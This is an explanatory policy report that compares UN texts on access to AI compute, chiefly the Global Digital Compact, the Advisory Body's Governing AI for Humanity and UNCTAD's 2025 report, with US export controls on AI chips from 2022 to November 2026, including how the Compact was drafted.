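# How UN reports and the Global Digital Compact treat access to AI computing power and export restrictions

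## What are the UN texts, and what are the chip controls they are set against?

Between 2024 and 2026 the United Nations produced a series of texts holding that all countries, and developing countries in particular, should share in artificial intelligence (AI), including the computing power it needs. Over the same years the United States used export licences to decide which foreign buyers could have the most capable AI chips, on the grounds that some of this hardware is too dangerous to sell without checking who gets it. American companies design most of those chips, so a US decision can determine what a data-centre operator in Jakarta or São Paulo is able to buy. Whether the UN texts conflict with the US controls depends on what each text commits governments to, and on which of several quite different controls is involved.

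### Compute and AI chips

Compute is the processing power used to train and run AI models. It comes mainly from AI chips, which are processors, usually graphics processing units (GPUs), that carry out many simple calculations at once. Data centres house thousands of these chips.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), a rule from the US Commerce Department's export-control office, explains why training an AI model takes so many chips. An AI model is a program that puts its input through a long series of mathematical operations. Numbers called weights set how much each operation counts, and before training the weights are useless and the output is largely meaningless. Developers feed in large quantities of data while an algorithm repeatedly evaluates the output and adjusts the weights until the output is good. The most advanced models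 have so many weights, and are trained on so much data, that developers need large clusters of linked chips to train them. Leading developers increased the computing power used for their largest models by many orders of magnitude in a decade. The bureau concluded that a government that can control where the large clusters are located can largely control who trains the most advanced models.

A trained model also needs chips each time someone asks it a question, but the user does not have to own them. "Access to AI" can therefore mean using someone else's model over the internet, renting chips in someone else's data centre, or owning chips. American rules have treated these very differently. Even the broadest rule, the 2025 framework, put no new restriction on using American models through applications and programming interfaces.

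### Four UN sources of unequal standing

The earliest of the UN sources is *Governing AI for Humanity*, the final report of the High-level Advisory Body on AI, published on 19 September 2024. Secretary-General António Guterres convened the body for twelve months from 26 October 2023. According to the United Nations' introduction to *Governing AI for Humanity*, the body's 39 members came from 33 countries and from government, business and civil society, and served in a personal capacity. No government is therefore answerable for the report. The members made seven recommendations, including a network that would offer compute to researchers. The United Nations noted in its announcement, *UN Secretary-General's High-level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence Releases Proposals* (2024), that 118 of its 193 member states, mostly in the global South, belonged to none of seven prominent AI governance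 initiatives.

Three days later the General Assembly adopted the United Nations' *Global Digital Compact* as an annex to the Pact for the Future, a wider declaration on international cooperation. In it, governments speak for themselves, using phrases such as "we commit" and "we recognize". They limited the whole text to "the non-military domain", which matters for chips because the American case for restricting them starts from military use.

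UNCTAD, the UN's trade and development body, published the *Technology and Innovation Report 2025: Inclusive artificial intelligence for development* on 7 April 2025. UNCTAD's *Technology and innovation report* page describes the series as biennial and aimed at developing nations. The report is the work of a secretariat, whose international civil servants analyse and advise. The remaining source is Guterres's own speeches and reports on AI. A Secretary-General speaks with the authority of the office but cannot make promises for member states.

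Only the Compact, then, could contain a promise by governments, and it is a General Assembly resolution. A resolution of this kind records what governments have agreed to aim for but does not by itself create a legal duty. A treaty does bind the states that ratify it, and a state that breaks one is legally responsible for the breach.

### How an American chip control works

An export control is a national rule that bans sending listed goods or technology abroad, or requires a licence to do so. The American system is based on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. According to GAO's *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026), a legal decision by the auditing office of Congress, the Commerce Department keeps a list of controlled items, requires licences to export them, re-export them from one foreign country to another or transfer them within a country, and investigates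 violations.

Chips are listed according to their performance, measured mainly by "total processing performance" (TPP), which is roughly a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. The strictest category, as the bureau defined it in the 2025 framework, covers chips of 4,800 TPP or more, as well as chips of 1,600 TPP or more if their performance is high enough relative to their area. Nvidia's H200, a data-centre chip that performs about 990 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, has a TPP of about 15,800.

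Whether an exporter needs a licence for a listed item depends on the destination, the buyer, the buyer's parent company and the intended use. Where a licence is needed, the bureau announces how it will judge applications. Under a "presumption of denial" the applicant should expect a refusal, while "case-by-case" review leaves the outcome open.

The controls apply to far more than goods shipped from the United States. Factories in Taiwan make most leading chips, but they use American technology, software and tools, so the United States claims authority to regulate those chips under what is known as the foreign direct product rule. A chip covered by the rule needs a licence only if its destination, buyer or use requires one.

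The bureau has said from the beginning that the controls serve national security. It argued in *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022) that China was using such chips to build advanced weapons, speed up military decisions and commit human rights abuses. By 2025 the stated dangers also included helping non-experts make chemical or biological weapons, and powerful cyberattacks. The 2018 act also treats American technological leadership as a matter of national security. The stated purpose is therefore both to keep the United States ahead in technology and to keep chips away from hostile armies, and the two aims justify restrictions on different sets of countries.

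### From October 2022 to December 2026

The first controls, issued on 7 October 2022, targeted China. The bureau added high-performance chips and the computers containing them to its control list, required licences for goods bound for Chinese supercomputers, and restricted the equipment China would need to make such chips itself.

A year later, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) revised the first rule and extended it to more countries. It required licences for exports to three US country groups, D:1 (countries of national-security concern), D:4 (countries of missile-technology concern) and D:5 (countries under a US arms embargo), but exempted close partners that appear in these groups. Exporters also needed a licence to sell anywhere in the world to a company if it or its ultimate parent was headquartered in Macau or an arms-embargoed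 country. Without this requirement, a Chinese firm could have bought through a foreign subsidiary. These rules were already in place when governments adopted the Compact.

The January 2025 framework, usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, was of another order. It required a licence to send the leading chips to any country at all and then sorted the world into tiers:

- Eighteen partners, among them Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, the United Kingdom and ten members of the European Union, could go on buying almost freely. None was in Africa, Latin America or South Asia.
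- Arms-embargoed countries and Macau stayed under the existing near-ban.
- Every other country got a ceiling of 790 million TPP for the whole of 2025 to 2027, equal to about 50,000 H200s.

There were three ways around the ceiling. A single buyer could receive up to 26.9 million TPP a year, about 1,700 H200s, without a licence. A government that gave the United States satisfactory security assurances could have its national ceiling doubled. A data-centre company that passed a security review could build far more, rising to just over 5 billion TPP per country by 2027. The Bureau of Industry and Security set those company allowances about twelve months, or one generation of models, behind the clusters it expected the most advanced training to need. It also required approved operators from the partner countries to keep at least three quarters of their AI computing power inside the partner group,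 and to put no more than 7% in any one country outside it. The bureau presented these controls as compatible with development, and affirmed American support for the UN's Sustainable Development Goals in the text. Buyers in the middle tier could "develop any AI models short of the frontier", but needed approval to reach the frontier.

None of this was put into practice. On 13 May 2025, two days before exporters had to comply, the new administration announced that it was rescinding the rule. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025) gave as one reason that the rule would have reduced dozens of countries to "second-tier status". A developing country might have made a similar complaint, but the administration was worried about damage to American diplomacy and business. The announcement did not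 repeal the rule. GAO found a year later that it was still legally in effect, though the department declined to enforce it, and that exporters were unsure which of the older requirements still held. Guidance from the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) confirmed that companies from arms-embargoed countries and Macau were still subject to a licence requirement, because that requirement predated the Diffusion Rule.

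The United States meanwhile loosened its policy towards China somewhat. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), in force from 15 January 2026, replaced a presumption of denial with case-by-case review for applications to ship H200-class chips from the United States to China or Macau. The seller must show, among other things, that American customers will not wait longer as a result, and that shipments of the product to China and Macau will not exceed half of those to American users. The change did not cover other arms-embargoed countries, so Sudan, one of the world's least developed countries, faced a stricter test for an H200 than China, the country the controls were designed to hold back.

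The rules now in force date from 19 November 2026. They formally remove most of the Diffusion Rule, restore licence requirements for the three country groups, add five countries by name and keep the worldwide reach over foreign-made chips, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The main change concerns renting computing power. Since 2009 the bureau had held that providing computing power over a network was not an export, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A Chinese company could therefore rent chips in a third country even though selling it those chips required a licence. The bureau said it aimed to stop such arrangements from getting round the controls on physical shipment, in *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American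 Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) ("super intelligence" is the administration's term for AI).

| Buyer or use | Licence needed for the leading chips in December 2026? | Origin of the requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Buyers in China and other arms-embargoed countries | Yes | 2022 for China, 2023 for the wider group |
| Companies anywhere with a parent in an arms-embargoed country or Macau | Yes | 2023 |
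| Buyers in the other two country groups, close partners excepted | Yes | 2023, restored in November 2026 |
| Buyers in Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand | Yes, except for qualifying companies with US headquarters | November 2026 |
| Data centres anywhere that provide more than 12 million TPP (about 760 H200s) to companies from arms-embargoed countries or Macau | Yes | November 2026 |
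| Buyers in all other countries | Not on account of their location | The 2025 worldwide requirement is gone |

Data centres that already served such customers above the threshold have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to obtain a licence. The public can comment until 19 January 2027, so details may still change.

### China, and everyone else

The charge that chip controls shut countries out of AI is stronger against some of these rules than others. The 2022 controls, and the parent-company and data-centre rules that followed, are aimed mainly at China, which has large data centres and makes its own AI chips. China objects that a rival is holding it back, whereas the UN texts set out to help countries that lack the means to develop AI. The same rules also apply to some very poor countries, including Sudan and Afghanistan, because the United States applies them to every country on its arms-embargo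 list.

The Diffusion Rule would have made the charge of exclusion much stronger. It would have capped chip exports to countries that the United States did not regard as adversaries, in order to keep the largest computing clusters in a small group of states. *Trump Rescinds Biden's AI Diffusion Rule, Huawei Chip Exports Crackdown Remains* (Crouse, 2025) gives India, Switzerland and Mexico as examples. Washington rescinded the rule without ever enforcing it, so it is not evidence that these countries are excluded now.

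The five countries added in November 2026 all belong to the Group of 77, the developing countries' bloc at the UN. Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, reported that they were named because of a "higher-than-normal risk" that chips sent there would end up elsewhere. Chips can still be sent to these countries under licence, and the rule sets no national quota. However, the exemption for American companies lets a qualifying American cloud firm fill a data centre in Malaysia without a licence, while a Malaysian firm has to apply for one. Malaysia may therefore host more computing power than it controls.

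Most countries in Africa and Latin America are on none of these lists. A university in one of those countries can order the leading chips without permission from the US government if it can pay for them and for the electricity to run them.

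## What do the UN's experts and officials say about access to compute?

The UN's experts also put price first among the obstacles to compute access. In *Governing AI for Humanity*, the UN's Advisory Body called the need for affordable compute "acute" and the lack of it one of the biggest barriers to entry in AI. The body wrote that this holds back companies in the global South and many start-ups and smaller firms in the global North. Its remedies concern money and sharing, as do those that Secretary-General António Guterres proposed a year later in a report on financing. Neither set of remedies addresses export rules.

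### How the Advisory Body described the shortage

Most AI developers rent the chips they train on from cloud companies, and many have partnered with a large one to secure a supply. The Advisory Body knew of a company in the global South that had spent $70 million on one three-month training run for a large language model. It added that owning the chips would have cost many times less than renting them, though that presumably holds only if the owner keeps them in use for years afterwards.

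The members illustrated how unevenly computers are spread by writing that none of the top 100 high-performance computing clusters "capable of training large AI models" was in a developing country. Only one African country appeared in the top 300. The claim is weaker than it sounds because it rests on TOP500, a twice-yearly ranking of supercomputers. The members admitted in a footnote that most of these machines have no GPUs and are of limited use for advanced AI. The ranking also misses many commercial data centres because owners enter it voluntarily. The claim also holds only if China is not counted as a developing country. UNCTAD's *Technology and Innovation Report 2025* (2025) counts it as one, and a Chinese machine, Sunway TaihuLight, was still in the top twenty of the June 2024 TOP500 list.

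The members also cited an UNCTAD figure from 2021 showing that two countries had half of the world's hyperscale data centres, the very large sites that cloud companies run. This figure is more relevant to access, because most developers rent computing power from such companies, but it predates the building boom that followed ChatGPT.

The body consulted more than 2,000 people, according to the United Nations. In an August 2024 survey, it asked experts what stops poorer countries from benefiting from AI. Most of the roughly 70 who answered that question rated lack of compute as an important barrier, and most said the same of poor infrastructure and a shortage of trained people. The body's members agreed that chips would not be enough, because "compute alone is of no value" without talent and data, and a data centre also needs reliable electricity and internet connections.

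They also thought that some compute was being wasted. Operators build supercomputers for peak demand, so the machines can stand idle at other times, and they go out of date quickly. Sharing them would use the spare hours, but it is technically difficult because different kinds of hardware do not easily work together and operators have to keep priority for urgent jobs such as weather forecasts.

### A network and a fund

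Two of the body's seven recommendations follow from this diagnosis. A capacity development network would link centres affiliated with the UN, ideally one or two in each region. Researchers and social entrepreneurs in places short of compute could use the network's machines to train models or adapt existing ones to local purposes. The members called the idea a "distributed-CERN", after the physics laboratory near Geneva where states pool money and equipment. They wanted the network to broker time on computers in many countries without becoming a "concentrator of hardware" itself.

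A global fund for AI would help to pay for this. Public and private donors would give cash or contributions in kind, such as computing time at below the market price. The United Nations report puts the need at $350 million to $1 billion a year, less than 1% of private investment in AI in 2023. That would have to cover training, data and model development as well as compute. At the price the company in the global South paid, $350 million would all go on five training runs.

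The members wanted the fund to "put a floor under the AI divide", meaning a minimum that every country could reach. The fund could not bring its users anywhere near the frontier, and the members wrote that they did not intend to guarantee compute that "even the wealthiest countries and companies struggle to acquire". They had in mind a shared cluster for small and medium-sized models, such as a model for training farmers in their own language. Developers could also use the cluster to adapt open models with local data, and would pay a reasonable fee for their time on it.

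In one sentence of the report, the members go further and write that rich countries have "both the capability and duty" to help others build up their AI capacity. Capacity includes skills, data and governance as well as infrastructure. A government could therefore pay generously into the fund and continue to restrict chip exports through licences without neglecting this duty, unless the restrictions kept chips from the projects it was paying for.

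The members cited no treaty as the source of the duty and did not say what should follow if a state ignored it. As experts serving in a personal capacity, they had no power to impose a duty on anyone. They argued partly that rich countries would themselves gain from a broader digital economy and a larger supply of skilled people. The duty is consistent with their refusal to guarantee access, because they thought rich countries owed poor countries an effort rather than a particular amount of compute.

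### What the Advisory Body said about restrictions

The Advisory Body did not discuss export controls in its report, although the American controls on China were almost two years old when it came out. The word "export" appears only in a chart that mentions "export-led" growth. The members attributed the difficulty of getting chips to supply chains and a narrow range of suppliers, and thought both might improve with time.

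*Governing AI for Humanity*, the report that proposed a global fund for AI, acknowledges "geopolitical competition pushing back against collaboration" in science and technology, but does not say who is competing or by what means. The wording may be so careful because the UN advisory body that wrote the report included both Chinese and American experts, and its members described the text as a majority consensus.

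In a passage of the summary on why AI governance needs worldwide membership, the members predicted that as AI spreads, people will believe less and less that "any one State or group of States could (or should) control it". The remark concerns AI in general, so it would be a stretch to read it as a verdict on chip licences. It could still serve as an argument against the controls, since the Diffusion Rule, issued four months later, was one state's attempt at such control.

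Elsewhere, the members wrote that states should set up "appropriate controls and processes" throughout the life of powerful AI systems to keep them away from criminals and terrorists. They were thinking of AI systems rather than chips, and of armed groups rather than countries, but they accepted the premise of any export control, which is that some people should not be able to get the technology.

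The closing pages cover how other institutions have combined access with security. States accept the International Atomic Energy Agency's safeguards on their nuclear activities, and in return the agency helps them use nuclear power peacefully. The Diffusion Rule similarly offered a higher ceiling in return for security assurances, but Washington alone set the terms.

The members doubted that the nuclear bargain would work for AI. Nuclear technology depends on specific materials, and states control much of what is needed to make it, whereas AI is spread across companies and countries, and turning it into a weapon may not be expensive or hard to hide. The members did not consider chips separately, but these objections apply less to AI chips than to AI as a whole, because chips are physical goods made in a few factories. The members did not recommend an international AI agency for the time being.

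### UNCTAD on who pays for the technology

UNCTAD examined the same gap by looking at the companies that develop the technology. In 2022, 2,500 companies carried out more than 80% of the world's business-funded research and development. UNCTAD's summary puts the top 100 companies' share at over 40% of the world total, but the main text seems to mean 40% of what the 2,500 companies spent, which would be closer to a third of the world total.

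Either way, the money is concentrated in a few countries. About half of the 100 companies have their headquarters in the United States and 13% in China, up from 2% ten years earlier. No other developing country is home to any of them. China and the United States together account for about two thirds of patents in what UNCTAD calls frontier technologies, a group of 17 that includes AI, robotics and gene editing. At the end of 2024 Nvidia was worth more than $3 trillion, close to Africa's annual economic output. UNCTAD offered that comparison only as an illustration, since it sets a company's total value against one year's production.

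Research budgets are only an indirect guide to who has chips, but they help explain why UNCTAD worried chiefly about market power. It warned that the leading technology companies are gaining control over AI's future and that their commercial motives may not match the public interest. It said a country's readiness for AI depends on infrastructure, data and skills, and it proposed, among other things, a shared international facility for AI infrastructure, similar to the Advisory Body's network.

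UNCTAD was more willing than the Advisory Body to attribute part of the gap to the decisions of rich governments. It wrote that "data and intellectual property policies in developed countries" can hinder innovation in developing ones. It did not mention export licensing there, though that would have been a relevant example.

### What became of the fund

Governments adopted the Compact without creating the fund. They asked the Secretary-General for voluntary financing options that took the Advisory Body's proposal into account. Guterres responded in July 2025 with a report to the General Assembly, the United Nations' *Innovative voluntary financing options for artificial intelligence capacity-building* (2025).

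He sorted countries into five tiers. Those in tier 0, the "AI nascent", have unreliable internet, unstable electricity and very little compute. Those in tier 4 train large models and have significant domestic compute. Countries in the two lowest tiers find it extremely hard to borrow from private investors, because the expected returns are too low for the risk.

The fund would therefore concentrate on tier 0. It would help each country reach a "minimum irreducible" capacity: some skills, data and models, a national strategy, and a small amount of local compute that the country could supplement with cloud services. Guterres called a minimum compute infrastructure "critical", partly because it strengthens a country's autonomy. Local compute in each country is a little more than the Advisory Body had asked for, since its network could have served many researchers from machines in other countries.

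He proposed an initial $1 billion to $3 billion for the fund, enough to move a group of countries from tier 0 to tier 1 in two to four years. The UN counts 92 member states as vulnerable because they are least developed, landlocked or small islands. If the fund were divided equally among them, each would get about $11 million to $33 million for skills, data and compute. Even $33 million is less than half of what the company in the global South paid for its training run.

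All the contributions would be voluntary. Besides ordinary grants from governments and foundations, Guterres suggested several less usual sources:

- Large technology platforms could donate between 0.01% and 0.05% of the value of certain transactions.
- Donor governments could promise payments over many years, and the fund could sell bonds against those promises to have the money at once. The vaccine alliance Gavi has raised money in this way.
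- Creditor countries could cancel debts if the debtor spent an equivalent sum on AI capacity.

He cited as a precedent for the first idea an airline ticket charge that has raised more than $2.5 billion for global health since 2006. But passengers have to pay that charge, whereas a technology company could decline to donate. The Advisory Body had pointed to a less encouraging precedent, the Joint SDG Fund, which supports the UN's development goals. The private sector had given that fund $83,155 since 2017, and nothing in 2023.

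Others have announced much larger sums. A 2025 summit on AI in Africa resolved to set up a $60 billion fund, and the European Union launched €200 billion of investment in AI. Guterres pointed out that several such announcements did not give a source for the money. Many were also national or regional, and he counted 48 vulnerable states outside Africa that might get nothing from them.

In February 2026 he asked for the top of his range. "Our target is $3 billion," he told the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi, as the United Nations reported, and he named affordable computing power among the things developing countries need. Donors had not pledged this sum. The UN nevertheless regards the request in the Compact as fulfilled. Its progress-tracking page, *Objective 5.9*, lists the submission of the financing report as the only milestone, and the entry is marked "Completed".

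Chip export controls would rarely hinder a fund of this size. Most of the 92 vulnerable states can import the leading chips without an American licence.

Sudan and Afghanistan are among the exceptions. The fund could offer either country money for chips, but the seller would still need a licence. A shared centre in another country might serve them more easily, because the new rule requires a licence for renting out computing power only above a threshold.

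### Guterres on chips and power

Guterres did not mention export controls in the financing report. The closest he came was writing that many countries face "resource and access constraints", without saying who or what constrains their access.

Guterres was blunter in New Delhi, where he said that neither "a handful of countries" nor a few billionaires should determine what becomes of AI, according to the United Nations' *UN Secretary-General's Remarks to the India AI Impact Summit Opening Ceremony* (2026). A critic of the chip controls could quote this, since the controls let one government decide who may buy chips. But Guterres named no country or rule in that sentence, and the reference to billionaires suggests that he had companies in mind at least as much as export licences. He made another general complaint about unequal access in Shanghai in July, when he warned that AI could widen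 global inequality without international cooperation, as Global Issues' *Guterres* (2026) reported.

At a UN meeting on AI governance in Geneva on 6 July 2026, Guterres voiced concern that powerful AI chips designed for civilian use are now reaching the battlefield, according to allAfrica's *From Ai to 'Killer Robots'* (2026). The US Bureau of Industry and Security had given much the same reason for its first chip controls, but Guterres called for worldwide controls on AI itself. In the same speech he asked for wider access for the billions of people who cannot use the technology.

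On 23 November 2026, four days after the latest American chip rules took effect, UN Secretary-General António Guterres urged governments to begin talks on a common framework for managing the risks of AI. allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026) quotes him as saying in Barbados that AI was driving "the biggest transfer of power in the history of humankind". He leaves office at the end of December, so his successor will have to look for the $3 billion.

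## What did governments promise in the Global Digital Compact?

In the Compact, governments promised to promote affordable compute in developing countries. They did not promise to supply it, pay for it or leave the trade in AI chips unrestricted. The General Assembly adopted the Compact by consensus, so no vote shows which governments favoured which clause. That day the Assembly voted 143 to 7, with 15 abstentions, not to consider a Russian amendment about interference in countries' domestic affairs, according to the Friedrich Naumann Foundation's *Global Digital Compact adopted by UN Member States*. Russia and Argentina dissociated themselves from the Compact, as the think tank CEPA noted in *UN Avoids Surrendering the Internet to Russia and China for Now*. The United States and China joined the consensus.

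### The clauses on compute

Governments used verbs of different strength in the Global Digital Compact. "We commit to" is the strongest, and "we will" states an intention. Governments wrote "we encourage" where action is left to anyone who chooses to take it, and "we recognize" where they acknowledged something without promising to act.

Compute appears in three consecutive paragraphs of the chapter on AI, and none of them contains the word "commit":

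- In paragraph 60, governments "encourage" international partnerships that would increase access to open AI models, training data and compute.
- In paragraph 61, they "will leverage" existing UN and other mechanisms to build capacity in high-performance computing in developing countries.
- In paragraph 62, they "will promote" cooperation between countries to support "affordable compute resources" in developing countries, along with data sets and local solutions.

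Paragraph 62 comes closest to a promise about compute, but it sets no amount or date. A government could keep it by paying for a regional computing centre, or perhaps just by organising talks about one. A government that refused all such cooperation would break it. It is much harder to argue that a government breaks it by requiring licences for chips bound for China if that government also supports a centre in Kenya.

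The same chapter does contain two commitments. In paragraph 52, governments commit to "equitable and inclusive approaches" to gaining the benefits of AI and reducing its risks. A critic of chip controls could quote this, but the wording is too vague for anyone to prove that a state has broken the commitment. In paragraph 56, governments commit to setting up a scientific panel on AI and a global dialogue on how to govern it. Anyone can check whether they have done so, but neither the panel nor the dialogue supplies chips.

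Governments made firmer commitments on internet access than on compute. In paragraph 10, they wrote, "We commit to connect all persons to the Internet." They also promised ways of financing connections for the remaining 2.6 billion people by 2030. They gave no such figure or deadline for compute.

### Clauses a critic of chip controls could cite

Critics of export restrictions can find stronger support outside the Compact's AI chapter, in principle 8(f). There, governments accepted that fair participation by all countries in the digital economy requires reducing "existing concentrations of technological capacity and market power". If the United States had enforced its AI Diffusion Rule, the rule would have conflicted with this principle by keeping the largest computing clusters among American partners.

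However, 8(f) is a principle to guide cooperation, and in it governments only "aim to ensure" that benefits are fairly distributed. They seem to have had companies in mind. At talks on 5 April 2024, the European Union asked for stronger language on concentrated power in the digital economy, "including private entities", according to a machine-generated transcript in Digital Watch's *(3rd meeting) Global Digital Compact* (2024). Iran complained about monopolies at the same meeting, and the principle appeared in the next draft. A critic can reply that governments did not limit the final wording to companies.

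In paragraph 21(a), governments committed to foster an "open, fair, inclusive and non-discriminatory digital environment for all" by 2030, so that small and medium-sized firms can compete in the digital economy. The American rules of November 2026 fit this commitment badly because they treat companies in that economy differently depending on their home country. They exempt qualifying US companies from a licence that a small Malaysian firm needs.

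Paragraph 21(a) gives critics their strongest argument, because the American exemption plainly depends on where a company is based. In its defence, a government could argue that a "digital environment" is a looser concept than a market in hardware. Trade treaties define discrimination by comparing how a state treats similar goods or suppliers, but the Compact doesn't define it at all. Governments also only have to "foster" the environment, which they can do in many ways while treating some foreign buyers differently.

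Governments also committed, in paragraph 21(e), to "maintain stable and resilient supply chains of global digital products and services". AI chips are digital products, and an export licence requirement can interrupt their supply. But a supply chain can be stable without being open to every buyer. A government defending export restrictions could also cite the word "resilient", which governments often use to justify depending less on rivals.

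A critic of export restrictions may find more support in paragraph 21(b) than in 21(e), although 21(b) concerns how rules are made rather than access to goods. In 21(b), governments promised to support efforts towards "predictable and transparent" legal frameworks. The United States was hardly predictable in handling the Diffusion Rule. It left the rule in law for eighteen months without enforcing it, and GAO found that exporters were unsure of their duties. But a government could license chip exports strictly and still honour 21(b), as long as buyers knew the rules.

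### Clauses a defender could cite

A defender of the chip controls would start with paragraph 4, where governments limited all their commitments to "the non-military domain". The United States justified its first chip controls by China's military use of AI, so it can argue that they fall outside the Compact. This argument is strong for a refusal to supply a weapons laboratory. It is weaker for a control on sales to a civilian cloud company, even if the purpose is to stop the chips from reaching an army later, and very weak if the aim is to keep American companies ahead. Paragraph 4 limits what the promises cover, but governments did not say whether a restriction on civilian buyers is exempt if its motive is military.

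Wherever governments mention technology transfer in the Compact (paragraphs 8(l), 18, 19 and 21(f)), they include the phrase "mutually agreed terms". This means that holders of a technology do not have to transfer it on terms they have not accepted. For example, a state could not cite the Compact to demand Nvidia's chip designs.

However, the phrase does not fit export controls neatly. In a typical dispute over a chip licence, the buyer and seller have already agreed on terms, and the seller's government prevents the sale. A critic could therefore say that the control stops the kind of transfer the Compact favours. The best reply for defenders of export controls is that governments promised only to "promote" transfer initiatives, not to allow every transfer that two companies agree on. It is also doubtful whether selling a finished chip is a transfer of technology, since the term usually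 refers to the knowledge needed to make or use something.

Under paragraph 64, states will carry out the Compact "respecting national policies and priorities and applicable legal frameworks". This makes more sense as permission for countries to choose how they meet the Compact's aims than as an exemption from them. The American export law of 2018 is an applicable legal framework, but if that were enough to exempt it, any state could disregard any commitment that its own laws contradicted. The paragraph also applies to the countries that buy the exports, since Malaysia's plans for its data centres are a national policy too.

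No single clause settles the argument over chip controls, but critics of the controls need more from the text than defenders do, because they have to find a promise that a control breaks. Defenders only have to show that the promises are too general for that.

### Where governments promised restraint

In the Compact, governments committed to "refrain" from specific conduct. Paragraph 23(d) covers "restrictions on the free flow of information and ideas" that are inconsistent with their duties under international law, and paragraph 29(d) covers "Internet shutdowns and measures that target Internet access".

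The shutdown clause, 29(d), is stricter than 23(d) because 23(d) covers only restrictions that international law already forbids. As late as July 2024, the draft of 29(d) also required any limits on internet access to be lawful, necessary and proportionate, which implied that some limits were acceptable. Governments removed that requirement before adoption, leaving an unqualified promise to refrain from shutdowns.

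Governments wrote nothing comparable about hardware exports. This was probably not an oversight, because a large group of countries had asked for language on trade restrictions five months before the Compact was adopted.

### How the text changed in 2024

At the meeting of 5 April, the two ambassadors leading the talks, from Sweden and Zambia, presented their first draft. Uganda, speaking for the Group of 77 and China, regretted that the draft did not put more emphasis on obstacles to obtaining digital technology, including unilateral coercive measures. The UN uses this term for economic, financial or trade restrictions, most often sanctions, that a state imposes without authority from the Security Council. Iran and China each made the same point separately. *Global Policy UN Watch* (2024) quotes a request to put the subject in the section on commitments and actions, where it would have had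 the most force.

Nobody at the April meeting argued against such a clause. The American delegate spoke about intellectual property, human rights and avoiding duplicate institutions. But unilateral measures do not appear in the first draft, the three later revisions or the adopted Compact.

The Compact did include one phrase from the request. China had asked for a "non-discriminatory environment for digital development", to be achieved partly by opposing unilateral measures, and Uganda had used similar words about the environment. Under the United Nations draft of May 2024, governments would commit to a non-discriminatory digital environment "for all", without further detail. The June draft narrowed the clause by tying it to small and medium-sized firms. Governments thus accepted the word "non-discriminatory" without the part about trade restrictions. This history counts against reading 21(a)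 as a hidden rule on export controls.

Negotiations on technology transfer went differently. The United Nations zero draft referred to "voluntary" transfer on mutually agreed terms in one clause and to transfer without conditions in two others. Uganda called this "excessive caveating" and said it was unacceptable to the group of developing countries. The next draft dropped "voluntary" but added "mutually agreed terms" to the two clauses that had been unconditional. Developing countries also did not obtain the better terms that governments had endorsed in the 2030 Agenda for Sustainable Development, the UN's 2015 development plan, which includes a target for transfer to developing countries "on concessional and preferential terms, as mutually agreed".

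| Text (2024) | Compute | Technology transfer | Money for AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero draft, April | Cooperation among developing countries on compute | "Voluntary" in one clause, no condition in two | A fund with a target of $100 million |
| Revision 1, May | Cooperation that includes richer countries, on "compute capacity" | "Mutually agreed terms" in three clauses | A fund starting with $100 million |
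| Revision 2, 26 June | Affordable compute, partnerships and high-performance computing | Unchanged | A fund with no amount |
| Revision 3, 11 July | As in June, with one mention fewer | The same condition in a fourth clause | "Financing options" and no fund |
| Adopted text, 22 September | As in July | As in July | Voluntary options that take the fund proposal into account |

Mentions of compute increased while the funding behind them shrank. All three compute clauses in the final text date from the United Nations draft of 26 June. In another paragraph of that draft, governments described international cooperation to help developing countries build "AI talent, data and compute capacities". By July, this phrase had become "AI capacities".

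The fund in the zero draft would have helped pay for compute, although its target was well below what the Advisory Body later proposed. Canada told the April meeting that it was deeply concerned about the scale of the new institutions and funds. Britain wanted "compelling evidence" that they were necessary. Other governments, including Japan and European Union members, also preferred to use existing bodies. These objections were about cost and duplication, and no delegation disputed that poorer countries lacked compute.

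The limit to non-military matters also came to cover more of the text. In June it applied to cybersecurity and to a passage about AI systems. The United Nations' *GDC Rev 3* (2024) moved it to paragraph 4, where it applies to the whole Compact. The same July draft added the supply-chain clause, so critics and defenders of chip controls each gained an argument from it.

The facilitators circulated that draft under a silence procedure, meaning it would count as agreed unless a state objected by 16 July. The *Civil Society Joint Brief on the UN Global Digital Compact* (2024) reports that states did object, and its signatories complained that the draft was not public. The Friedrich Naumann Foundation counted more than ten objectors and named cross-border data and military uses of technology among the issues in dispute. In the final weeks, negotiators restored a reference to the fund proposal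 but added nothing on trade restrictions.

### What other General Assembly texts contain

Negotiators who wanted a clause on trade restrictions could have used one from the 2030 Agenda, which was adopted by consensus. In paragraph 30, states are "strongly urged to refrain from" applying "unilateral economic, financial or trade measures not in accordance with international law" and the UN Charter, where these impede development. "Urged" is weaker than the Compact's "commit", and the clause covers only measures that some other rule already makes unlawful. A state that considers its export controls lawful therefore has no reason under the clause to drop them.

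Governments repeated this appeal, in nearly the same words, in the trade section of the Pact for the Future. The Compact is an annex to the Pact, so governments may have left the subject out of the Compact because they had dealt with it a few pages earlier. This explanation is somewhat plausible, especially since they described the Compact as "rooted in the 2030 Agenda". But even if it is right, the appeal carries over to the Compact only with its qualification.

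Neither of the General Assembly's two AI resolutions of 2024 has a clause against unilateral measures or export controls, which helps to explain why the United States and China could each support the other's text. In Resolution 78/265, which the United States proposed and the Assembly adopted by consensus in March, governments agreed to help developing countries benefit from AI and to narrow the gaps between countries. Resolution 78/311, a Chinese proposal on building AI capacity, passed by consensus on 1 July, between the Compact's second and third revisions. It calls for a non-discriminatory business environment for AI, which is close to the Compact's paragraph 21(a) but not limited to small firms.

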